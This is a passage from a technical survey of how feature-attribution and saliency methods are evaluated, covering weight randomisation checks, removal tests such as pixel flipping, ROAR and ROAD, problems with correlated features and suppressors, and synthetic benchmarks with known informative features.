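Suppose each layer has two units. The first unit passes 70% of its share to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second unit passes on 40% and 60%. If the whole score starts at the first unit, the shares after four layers are 57.5% and 42.5%. If it starts at the second, they are 56.7% and 43.3%. The starting point, which represents the class, has almost no influence on the result. The percentages for each layer form a matrix, and products of such matrices generally converge in this way, although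 negative entries can prevent it. When they do converge, the last layers can do little more than rescale the map.

The effect also appeared in real networks. For a photograph containing a cat and a dog, this variant of LRP produced nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Sixt and colleagues note that SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and LIME don't have this problem, because they use either the true gradient or only the model's outputs. The argument about non-negative matrices doesn't apply to Guided Backpropagation. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a single theory that covers both that method and LRP.

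### The choice of task

A map can also stay the same for a legitimate reason. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit on a blank background. A random network may therefore respond mostly to the digit, as a trained network should. The two maps may then agree and both be correct.

They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on a different part of the image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halves. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. In the examples they show, the gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and in the paired photographs both methods highlighted the espresso.

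This refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation doesn't depend on the model. It doesn't show that the method can explain why the network chose one class over another, since the trained and random networks differed in every layer, and the early layers can shape the map even under Nie and colleagues' theory.

### Noise and the order of the layers

Binder and colleagues object to using the weight test to rank methods, with the method whose map changes most ranked best. They started from the observation that Guided Backpropagation and LRP did worse than the gradient on the weight test, but much better at finding the regions of a photograph that lower the classifier's output when blurred.

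A randomisation test that compares maps by SSIM favours noisy ones. SSIM depends on how the scores in two maps vary together, and the scores in two unrelated noise maps don't. A method that ignored the model and returned new random numbers each time would therefore get a nearly perfect result. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, so some of their success on the test may have nothing to do with the weights.

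The other reason is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the early layers don't respond to a pixel, later layers can't either, so a correct map should give it a score of zero both before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to survive. Suppose one group of units is five times as active as another of the same size, and the next layer gets random weights. When the more active group contributes positively to a unit in that layer, the chance that the less active group contributes more is only about 6%. Some networks also have connections that skip layers. In ResNet-34, for example, randomising a single layer left the class scores highly correlated with the original ones, so the maps should have stayed similar too.

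Binder and colleagues accept that a map should respond to the weights, but they would use the randomisation test only to decide whether the weights have any effect. That seems right. Their objection applies less to the cat and dog example, where the weights stayed the same and only the class being explained changed.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One of these, the smooth version, randomises the model's layers from the bottom up and averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing. Averaging reduced the noise that had made the maps look different, so the gradient and SmoothGrad maps from the randomised model became much more similar to the originals, while the similarity for Guided Backpropagation barely changed. The largest gap between methods shrank only slightly, from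 about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16.

Their efficient version randomises the whole network and, rather than comparing maps, measures how much the entropy of the scores rises. Higher entropy means the scores are spread more evenly over their range of values. This test ranked Guided Backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original order. In some settings SmoothGrad ranked slightly below a method that assigns scores at random.

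It isn't obvious that a good explanation should become more complex when the network becomes random, so the new order is no more authoritative than the old one. The original test and both revisions mostly scored between 0.5 and 0.75 on a reliability scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). But the maps from every method that Hedström and colleagues tested changed to some degree, so all the methods passed if any change counts as a pass.

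### Recent uses of the weight test

Researchers still use the weight test in 2026, often to check a method on their own model. SmoothGrad did rather badly in *FedXCrop* (2026), which tested a classifier of crop diseases on 40 apple images. The numbers are average rank correlations with the original map:

| Randomised part of the network | GradCAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
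| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also the next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| The whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails and that low-level image structure determines much of its map. The first two rows are weaker evidence for this than the last, because a correct map may also change little when only the top layers are random. (GradCAM uses the classifier's weights almost directly, so its map has to change.) In the last row, nothing the network learned is left, so the remaining correlation of 0.26 must come from the image and the design of the network. That correlation is modest, and SmoothGrad's map clearly does depend on the weights.

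Integrated Gradients has done better on weather models than on photographs. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) randomised all the weights of a graph-based forecasting model at once and found that the method performed fairly well. In *GeoXplain* (2026), which used the forecasting model Aurora, the method's maps became almost constant once every layer was random, so they were not merely copies of the weather data. However, a random network may hardly respond to its input, and then almost any method based on the network's response will return a blank map.

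The result can still depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a network for medical images that produces its own map. When the map after randomisation was compared with the original, the rank correlation between patches was negative, and the top 10% of patches overlapped no more than expected by chance. The cosine similarity was still 0.963, which alone would have suggested a clear failure. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values.

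The similarity measure would also matter for LIME's image maps, because the borders between superpixels come from the photograph, not the classifier. Two maps with unrelated scores can therefore share many edges, even if the scores depend entirely on the model.

### Passing the tests and crediting a suppressor

Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient. A method could pass them without explaining anything. For example, it could seed a random number generator with the network's weights and display the output as a map, which would change completely with every new set of weights.

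Sensible methods can also pass while giving credit to uninformative features. In the earlier model f(x) = x1 − x2, x2 contains only noise, and the gradient is (1, −1). Replacing the trained weights with random weights of 0.3 and 1.2 changes the gradient to (0.3, 1.2), so the gradient passes the weight test. It also passes the label test, because training on enough examples with shuffled labels brings both weights close to zero. SmoothGrad gives the same scores as the gradient, so both methods pass while giving x1 and x2 scores of equal size and opposite sign in the original model.

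Conversely, Kindermans and colleagues developed PatternAttribution to keep this kind of noise from getting credit, but when Sixt and colleagues randomised the last layer of VGG-16, its map flipped sign and was otherwise almost unchanged.

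## Removal tests and the problem of unrealistic inputs

A map that changes completely when the network's weights change can still mark the wrong pixels. Removal tests check the marked pixels more directly. If a classifier relies on certain pixels, deleting them should worsen its predictions much more than deleting the others. But every pixel in an image must have a value, so the tester has to replace the deleted pixels with something, and the result may be unlike any image in the training data.

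### Pixel flipping

The simplest removal test is pixel flipping, also known as deletion. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. Rank the pixels of an image by their attribution scores.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with a neutral value or random noise.
3. Record the classifier's output for the class in question.
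4. Repeat with more and more pixels, and plot the output against the number removed.

A steep fall indicates a good ranking, so a small area under the curve is better. The tester can also delete the lowest-ranked pixels first, in which case the output should stay high. Gevaert and colleagues stop after 15% of the pixels, because the image becomes less realistic with every deletion. They cite Tomsett and colleagues, who found that the results depend heavily on the replacement value and on whether the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked pixels are deleted first.

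### Height and weight

Replacing an input's value causes problems when that input is correlated with others. Suppose a model predicts the right dose of a drug from height and weight, and in the training data weight in kilograms is always height in centimetres minus 100. The three formulas below then fit the data equally well. To test the importance of weight, someone takes a person who is 200 cm tall and weighs 100 kg, and changes the weight to 50 kg, the weight of a person who is 150 cm tall.

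| Formula for the dose | 200 cm, 100 kg | 200 cm, 50 kg |
|---|---|---|
| weight | 100 | 50 |
| height − 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 · weight − (height − 100) | 100 | 0 |

Weight seems to matter a lot, not at all, or twice as much as in the first formula, and each answer is correct for its formula. But the training data contain nobody who is 200 cm tall and weighs 50 kg, so the data do nothing to determine which formula the model learns.

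Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, studied this effect in permutation importance, which shuffles one column among the rows and measures how much worse the predictions become. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column makes it predict outcomes for pregnant men. In their simulation, the target was a weighted sum of ten features. Five of these had a weight of 1, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. With random forests and neural networks, permutation importance ranked these two above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. With linear regression, the ranking was correct.

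A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which predicts from the training rows it has grouped together. Hooker and Mentch trained forests on data where x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9 and the target depended on x1 but not on x2. No training rows resemble an input with high x1 and low x2, so some trees rely on rows where both features are high, and others on rows where both are low. The prediction therefore changes with x2. The forest uses x2 mostly for inputs that rarely occur. More training data removed the over-ranking when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

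Interventional Shapley values and LIME's default method for tables also combine values without regard to their correlation. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, tested interventional Shapley values on an outlier detector. In 99% of their artificial rows, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. The detector found every outlier, and a correct explanation should give those five features the five highest scores. Interventional Shapley values failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional Shapley values made far fewer errors.

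The errors arose because mixing values from different rows breaks the correlations, and the detector is designed to flag rows with broken correlations. Many of the mixed rows were therefore outliers themselves. This case is unusually hard for the interventional version, but it shows that the scores for a real prediction can be wrong even when the model makes no mistakes on real data. Developers can also exploit the difference between realistic and unrealistic inputs to deliberately produce misleading attribution scores.

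One remedy is to restrict the shuffling. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) transform each column so that its values follow a bell curve. They then predict the feature from all the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, and convert the result back. If the feature is weight, for example, a tall person gets a different weight that is still plausible for a tall person. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if the transformed columns are jointly Gaussian. However, the resulting score measures only what a feature adds to the others, so two identical features would both score zero even if the model depended entirely on the pair.

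### Gradients can change while predictions do not

Using gradients does not necessarily avoid this problem, even though a gradient involves only tiny changes to the input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that two classifiers can give the same probabilities for every input and still have different gradients for their logits, the scores that softmax converts into probabilities.

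An image classifier usually computes a number fi(x) for each class i, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

pi(x) = exp(fi(x)) / Σ exp(fj(x))

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(g(x)), so the probabilities stay the same. But the gradient of every logit changes by ∇g(x), which can be any vector.

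A model with two classes might have the logits f1 = 2·x1 + 3·x2 and f2 = 3·x2. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, 2·x1, so they ignore x2. But the gradient of f1 is (2, 3), and SmoothGrad gives the same scores. Gradient methods give zero to a feature that the explained output ignores, but the output explained here is f1, which depends on x2. In this example, taking the gradient of f1 − f2 instead gives (2, 0), so x2 gets a score of zero.

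Gradients of logits often show recognisable objects, which is puzzling if those gradients can be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier contains an implicit model of the data. With suitable scaling, exp(fi(x)) can be used to estimate how common the image x is among images of class i. The gradient then shows which changes would make the image more typical of its class, which isn't the same as showing why the classifier preferred that class to the others.

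To test this idea, they trained versions of a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had an extra training term that pulled the implicit model towards the real distribution of images, and another had a term that pushed it away. The first produced clearer gradient maps, which were more reliable for finding pixels that could be replaced without lowering accuracy. The second produced noisier and less useful maps. The first version's gradients were also better for identifying the original network's unimportant pixels than that network's own gradients.

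This supports the idea that the structure in gradient maps comes partly from the data, but it isn't conclusive. A version that only penalised large gradients also did well, so smoother gradients alone might explain the improvement. The first version was also less accurate than the original (72.2% compared with 78.0%).

The argument about logits also applies to pixel flipping, because a tester who records the change in a logit is measuring how typical the altered image is under the implicit model. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend recording probabilities or accuracy instead. The benchmark by Gevaert and colleagues uses logits, so it is open to this objection.

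### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the accuracy loss in a removal test comes from unrealistic images. They used ResNet-50, a standard classifier that reached 76.7% accuracy on ImageNet. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information was still in the images, and the original network had failed largely because it had not been trained on such images.

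Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), therefore trains a new network after each removal. They computed attribution maps for all the training and test images, then replaced between 10% and 90% of the pixels with the average colour, starting with the highest-scoring ones. For each setting, they trained five networks from scratch. They used ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds). The table gives the accuracy in per cent after they removed 90% of the pixels, with lower accuracy indicating a better ranking.

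| How the pixels were ranked | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.7 | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| At random | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| SmoothGrad | about 70 | 83.1 | 65.0 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 11.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |

Squared SmoothGrad squares the gradients of the noisy copies before averaging them. It did far better than random removal, while the plain gradient and ordinary SmoothGrad did worse.

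Much of SmoothGrad's poor result may come from the signs of its scores. Pixels with strongly negative scores counted as the least important, so they were removed last. Hooker and colleagues also ran the opposite test, keeping only the highest-ranked pixels. On Birdsnap, networks trained on SmoothGrad's top 10% of pixels reached 64.6% accuracy, almost the same as the 65.0% for its bottom 10%. Both ends of the ranking preserved nearly all the information, which suggests that pixels with large scores of either sign were useful. Squaring the plain gradient's scores, which removes their signs, made that method slightly better than random removal.

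Squared SmoothGrad did much worse when the researchers kept its top pixels instead of removing them. With 10% of the pixels left, accuracy was 55.3% on Birdsnap, well below ordinary SmoothGrad, and 63.3% on ImageNet, compared with 63.6% for random pixels. Hooker and colleagues regard keeping pixels as the less discriminating test, but it is still odd that the same ranking can be by far the best in one test and no better than chance in the other.

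### Redundant pixels

Neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, which is why a network can do so well with a random tenth of them. This redundancy makes ROAR hard to interpret. If a model uses x1 and ignores an identical feature x2, a correct method gives all the credit to x1. But when the tester removes x1 and retrains, the new model uses x2 and the accuracy doesn't fall, so the correct scores look worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and remove pixels in several stages, hoping to see a sudden drop in accuracy once the last of the redundant features is gone.

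Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark because a retrained model can use different parts of the image. In their view, ROAR measures which features are informative in the data, whereas the attribution methods are supposed to explain the original model.

Hooker and colleagues justified retraining with an artificial dataset that illustrates the difference. All 16 of its features contain noise from a common source, but only four contain the signal. As an example of the worst possible ranking, they removed the 12 uninformative features first. The accuracy of a linear model fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until they began removing the informative features. They concluded that only ROAR had revealed the bad ranking.

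But the 12 features are suppressors. The best linear model gives them weight to cancel the common noise, so the original model did use them, and the fall in accuracy without retraining was a correct finding about that model. The retrained model could do without them because the four informative features contain the same noise in different proportions, so a model can cancel most of it by combining them.

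### ROAD and newer tests

The removed area can also reveal the answer. Suppose a classifier has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution map marks the object, and the tester replaces it with grey. A retrained network can then solve the task from the position of the grey patch, so the accuracy stays high and the good map scores poorly.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that the pattern of removed pixels can itself reveal an image's class. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but showed them only which pixels a test would remove, not the colours. Accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for the full images. The patterns that gave this result came from SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients.

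The ROAD (RemOve And Debias) test hides the removed area by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If some neighbours are missing too, the test solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It also adds a little noise so that a network can't detect the filled pixels by their exact averages.

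ROAD's filling made the results much more consistent. When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the ranking of eight attribution methods based on removing the most important pixels first had a correlation of −0.01 with the ranking based on removing the least important first. With ROAD's filling, the correlation was 0.61. Retraining also no longer made much difference to the rankings, so ROAD omits it, which reduces computing time by about 99%. When the most important pixels were removed first, SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients moved from last to first among the four variants of Integrated Gradients, so a method's poor result on ROAR may come from the grey filling.

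ROAD does not solve every problem. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of choosing which pixels to remove, neither of which depends on the model. On CUB-200, another collection of bird photographs, a retrained network had 62.0% accuracy after a random 90% of the pixels were removed, but only 5.3% after a single random rectangle of the same size was removed. Scattered pixels are easier to reconstruct from their neighbours than a large connected area. Some of squared SmoothGrad's success on ROAR could have the same cause, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that it tended to remove whole objects.

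Song and colleagues then blurred finished attribution maps. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. A blurred map may sometimes rank the inputs better, because averaging over neighbours cancels noise. But noise reduction can't explain the results for the random rectangles, so a better ROAR result alone is not good evidence that a map is more accurate.

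*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) lists several studies that found problems with replacing removed pixels with a fixed value. *F-Fidelity* (2024) still uses a fixed value, but prepares the model by first training it a little further on images with randomly chosen pixels missing. The test then never removes more pixels than the model was trained to handle. Because the missing pixels in this extra training are random, their positions carry no information about the class. But the tested model still differs slightly from the one that produced the attribution scores.

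### Gradients and the place where the signal could have been

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) changed ROAR to compare both ends of a ranking. They trained one network on images showing only the pixels with the largest gradient magnitudes, and another on images showing only those with the smallest. They then subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's, a difference that averages zero for a random ranking.

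The result was positive for simple networks trained on photographs of house numbers and close to zero on images of clothing. For deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever less than 40% of the pixels were kept, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest. The results were much better for networks that had undergone adversarial training, which uses images with small changes chosen to cause as many errors as possible. Larger changes during training improved the results further.

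Because nobody knows which pixels the networks used in these photographs, Shah and colleagues also built a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains the same square pattern in every image. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square almost never changed their predictions. Yet the gradients of normally trained networks highlighted both the digit and the square, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

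When the digit was always on top, the gradients of normal networks also highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues concluded that gradients also mark places where the signal appears in other images, and called this feature leakage. They proved that it can occur in a simplified version of the task, for a very wide network with one hidden layer.

A small example shows why adversarial training helps. Suppose an input has five positions. One contains the label, 1 or −1, and the others contain 0. A model that sums the five positions always gives the right label, and its gradient is 1 at every position, including the four empty ones. This gradient is correct, because putting a small value into an empty position would change the sum. But no real input has nonzero values in two positions, so the gradient at the empty positions describes the model's response to unrealistic inputs.

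Suppose that an opponent can change every position by up to 0.35. If the label is 1, lowering all five positions by 0.35 changes the sum to 1 − 5 · 0.35 = −0.75, which has the wrong sign. A robust model could set values between −0.35 and 0.35 to zero and move all others 0.35 closer to zero before summing. It would classify the original data just as well, and its gradient would be 1 at the position with the label and 0 at the empty ones. SmoothGrad would bring some of the leakage back, because its noise can push an empty position past the threshold. With noise of σ = 0.4, which is 20% of the range from −1 to 1, each empty position would get a score of 0.38, compared with 0.95 for the label.

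### When the test and the method make the same error

Removal tests can also reward a method for giving credit to a suppressor. Wilming and colleagues proved this for their Gaussian example, where x1 contains the target plus noise and x2 contains only noise that is correlated with it. They modelled pixel flipping in its simplest form, by setting a feature's weight to zero and measuring how much the average squared error rises:

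importance of feature j = E[(y − f without xj)²] − E[(y − f)²]

As before, the best classifier is f = a·(y + r), where the remaining noise r has the variance s1²·(1 − c²). Without x2, the output is a·(y + η1), and its noise has the full variance s1². The noise is independent of the target, so the two errors are

with x2: (1 − a)² + a²·s1²·(1 − c²)

without x2: (1 − a)² + a²·s1²

and the importance of the suppressor is the difference, a²·c²·s1². It is positive whenever the two noises are correlated. With the values used before (s1² = 0.8, s2² = 0.5 and c = 0.8), it is about 0.25, compared with 1.02 for x1. Permutation importance doubles the suppressor's value to 0.51.

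Wilming and colleagues therefore regard such tests as attribution methods in their own right. If someone uses pixel flipping to grade other methods, those that give credit to x2 will agree with the test, and the linear activation pattern, which gives x2 a score of zero, will seem to have missed an important feature. That verdict is fair if the question is what the model uses. But if the question is which features are informative, the test and the methods that agree with it are wrong in the same way, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

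The classifier's error rate rises by the same amount whether the tester sets x2 to its average, replaces it with a more realistic value predicted linearly from x1, or trains a new model on x1 alone.

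## Synthetic data in which the informative features are known

When two attribution maps of a photograph disagree, researchers cannot check which one is right, because they don't know which pixels are informative. They can avoid this problem by generating the data themselves. If they fill images with random noise and add a bright square to just one class, only the pixels in the square are informative. They can then train a model on these images, run an attribution method on it and compare the scores with the known informative pixels.

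But the reference answer describes the data, and the model may use different features. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, note that "ground truth" can mean either the features responsible for the target in the process that generated the data or the features that influence the trained model's output, even if the model has learned something wrong. For the earlier model f(x) = x1 − x2, where x2 contains only noise, the data-based answer is x1 alone, so a method that credits both features fails by that standard, although it matches the model-based answer. Many benchmarks use the data-based answer, which is available before anyone has trained a model.

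### Linear images with suppressor pixels

Wilming, Budding and colleagues built 8-by-8-pixel images from a signal, a distractor and correlated noise. The signal depends on the class and appears in the upper left and lower left corners. The distractor, a random number unrelated to the class, appears in the upper left and upper right corners. The right half of the image is therefore uninformative by itself, but a classifier can use the upper right corner to subtract the distractor from the upper left.

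Three pixels are enough to show what happens:

xA = y + 2ρ + noise

xB = y + noise

xC = ρ + noise

Here y is the class (−1 or 1), the distractor ρ has variance 1, and each pixel has its own noise with variance 0.1. The best linear weights for pixels A, B and C are proportional to 0.22, 1 and −0.39. A map of their absolute values ranks the uninformative pixel C above the informative pixel A. The linear activation pattern, which is each pixel's covariance with the output, gives A and B equal scores and C zero.

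Wilming, Budding and colleagues scored the maps in two ways. The first, AUROC, is the probability that a random informative pixel gets a higher score than a random uninformative one. In the three-pixel example, B scores higher than C but A doesn't, so the map of weights gets 0.5, the same as guessing. The second is the share of informative pixels among those above a threshold, which is set so that at least 90% of the uninformative pixels fall below it. Missing informative pixels hardly lowers this second score, which is fair because a model need not use all of them.

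Linear classifiers were trained on 100 synthetic datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths. Even when the signal was strong enough for almost perfect classification, the median AUROC of LIME (with binning turned off) levelled off at about 0.6. Permutation importance did no better. Shapley values and LRP had moderate results, while the activation pattern and several related methods came close to 1. Permutation importance and LRP gave much more credit to the upper right corner, which contains no signal, than to the lower left, where the signal is cleanest.

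The test's design almost guaranteed that the activation pattern would succeed, because the pattern estimates how strongly each pixel varies with the signal, and the reference answer consists of the pixels that contain the signal. If the reference had been the classifier's own weights, crediting the upper right corner would have been correct.

The experiment shows that suppressors can get a lot of credit in a model with 64 features trained on limited data, not only in a two-feature formula. How much they get depends on how strong the designers made the distractor.

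### T and L shapes on noisy backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the approach to non-linear problems. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels and contain T-shaped or L-shaped figures made of four blocks. There are four tasks:

- Linear: one class has a T near the top left and the other an L near the bottom right, added to the background.
- Multiplicative: the shapes are in the same places, but they scale the background's brightness instead of adding to it.
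- Moved or rotated: the T or L can be anywhere in the image and in any of four orientations.
- XOR: every image contains both shapes, each lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether the two match.

The background is white noise (in which every pixel is independent), smoothed noise or a photograph. Clark and colleagues trained a linear classifier, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, and made the shapes strong enough that average test accuracy reached at least 80%.

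The smoothing turns background pixels into suppressors. With this filter, two background pixels five pixels apart have a correlation of about 0.94. A classifier can therefore use a pixel just outside the shape to estimate much of the background behind the shape and subtract it. The accuracies suggest that the classifiers did this. On the linear task, the linear classifier got 89.7% of the white-noise images right and 100% of the smoothed ones, even though the shape was fainter in the smoothed images (a weight of 2% in the mix, compared with 3%).

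One of their measures is the share of the total score, ignoring signs, that falls inside the shape. Another, the earth mover's distance, measures how far the scores would have to move to cover the shape. By these measures, most methods did worse on smoothed noise than on white noise, most clearly when the shapes moved or rotated. No method was best throughout. The 16 methods tested included the plain gradient but not SmoothGrad. Gjølbye and colleagues later used the same images to test PatternLocal, a method designed to avoid crediting suppressors.

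LIME's maps often made no sense for any of the three classifiers, although LIME did better on a version of the data with 8 by 8 pixels. The software's default settings are probably the reason. Captum, the library that Clark and colleagues used, treats every pixel as a separate feature unless the user groups them, and its version of LIME draws only a few dozen perturbations by default, far too few to estimate 4,096 weights. The result is a warning about those settings, but only weak evidence about LIME with superpixels and 1,000 perturbations.

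On smoothed backgrounds, a Laplace filter, which is a simple edge detector that ignores the classifier, beat nearly all the attribution methods when the shapes moved or rotated, and also on the XOR task. A rough calculation explains why. Suppose the filter multiplies a pixel's brightness by four and subtracts the brightness of its four direct neighbours. In white noise, its typical response is about 4.5 times the background's standard deviation. In the smoothed noise, the typical response is only about 1.4% of the standard deviation, while the slightly blurred edge of a shape one standard deviation brighter than the background produces about 11%, so the shape stands out for any edge detector.

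A high score on these images is therefore no evidence that a map depends on the model. A method that copied edges from the picture, as some did in the randomisation tests, could score very well. But the filter's success doesn't prove that the other maps were wrong about their networks, since a network can use the background around the shape to make accurate predictions.

Clark and colleagues also say that their reference answer for the XOR task matches the rule that an important feature must be associated with the target. This seems mistaken, because each shape is lighter than the background half the time in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the class. The pixels are informative only jointly, like the two switches of the staircase lamp. The reference answer is sensible, but it follows from how the images were made, not from the association rule.

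### The Bank Underground simulation

Cickovic and Serafino (2026), of the Bank of England's model review division, described a simulation in *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the staff blog Bank Underground. They generated tables with 50,000 rows and 50 features, and a target that was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one version and correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20, which they consider typical of credit and economic data.

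They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network. They explained each model with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average output changes as one feature varies. They measured the rank correlation between each method's ranking and the ranking of the true coefficients for the top ten features. They repeated the procedure 500 times.

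With independent features, the rank correlation was close to 1. With correlated features, most medians fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative correlations. For comparison, moving the most important of ten features to last place and leaving the others in order lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.45. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the list or out of the top ten, while features with little or no weight moved up.

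Cickovic and Serafino blame the attribution methods, which they say assume independent features. Their experiment can't establish this, because they compared the attribution scores with the coefficients that generated the data and not with the fitted models. Suppose the target is x1, x2 is a close copy of x1, and a model has learned 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2. Their comparison would give full marks to a method that wrongly gives x1 all the credit, and would mark down a method that correctly gives both features equal credit.

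Some of the fall probably comes from learning. Hooker and Mentch had already found that a random forest can come to depend on a feature only because it is correlated with one that matters. Linear regression differs because 50,000 rows are enough to estimate the weights well. If the features have variance 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, the standard error of a weight is about 0.02, rising to only 0.07 if the other features predict 90% of that feature's variance. Much larger errors require a combination of features that hardly varies. In that case, according to Sharma's *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026), the weights can fluctuate strongly from one dataset to the next.

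Correlation doesn't affect the attribution step for a linear model either. The average size of a feature's interventional Shapley value depends only on the feature's weight and how widely its values are spread. If SHAP still ranked the linear regression's features badly, unequal spreads among the correlated features may be the cause. The ranking of the coefficients would then be the wrong reference even for a perfectly fitted model, because coefficients don't account for spread. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, object for related reasons to using raw coefficients as the reference for LIME and SHAP. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) notes that the practice is common.

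Comparing the scores with the fitted regression weights, adjusted for spread, would have separated the two kinds of error. The warning applies in either case to a lender who wants to know what drives defaults, because the ranking often did not match the process behind the data. Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping correlated features and reporting one score per group, which would help with both errors.

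### Trained networks can use pure noise

Even without correlated inputs, the data-based and model-based answers can differ greatly. *AGOP-IxG* reports tests on three artificial tasks with 20 features, of which only five or six affect the label. The table gives the average percentage of credit given to the remaining features.

| Method | Linear task | Sparse non-linear task | Interaction task |
|---|---|---|---|
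| Gradient times input | 30 | 46 | 54 |
| Integrated Gradients | 25 | 45 | 53 |
| SHAP | 16 | 41 | 50 |
| LIME | 17 | 62 | 63 |
| AGOP-IxG | 7 | 24 | 40 |

All of this credit is false by the data-based standard. But gradient times input gives zero to a feature that the model ignores, so its nonzero scores for the noise features show that the networks used them. The networks had also reached 100% accuracy on training labels that contained random errors, which they could do only by memorising the errors.

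The paper excludes test cases that the network got wrong, because the network might have used other features there. But the same network handles both kinds of case, so the exclusion doesn't remove the problem. The new method, AGOP-IxG, filters out directions in which the network's gradients are usually small. This improves its score, but perhaps partly by hiding noise features that the network really uses.

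High test accuracy doesn't show that a network used only the informative features either. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes images of geometric shapes on busy backgrounds and takes the shape as the reference answer because the networks reached about 99% accuracy. This accuracy is reasonable evidence that the networks didn't rely on the background alone, but they could still have used parts of it as suppressors.

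### Reference answers from the model's own function

One solution is to leave out training. In one experiment, *ShapBPT* (2026) replaced the image classifier with a formula that returns the visible share of an object's pixels, so that the object was the correct answer by definition. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small networks by hand so that each network computes a known function. AttributionLab, another benchmark, takes a similar approach. In *XAI-Units*, the reference score for a feature is usually the change in output when zero replaces its value. The table shows the mean squared error of three methods on the *XAI-Units* networks.

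| Function | LIME | Integrated Gradients | Sampled Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Some features cancel others | 0.179 | 0.175 | 0.055 |
| A feature's weight depends on another feature | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.073 |
| Logical AND | 0.064 | 0.000 | 0.010 |

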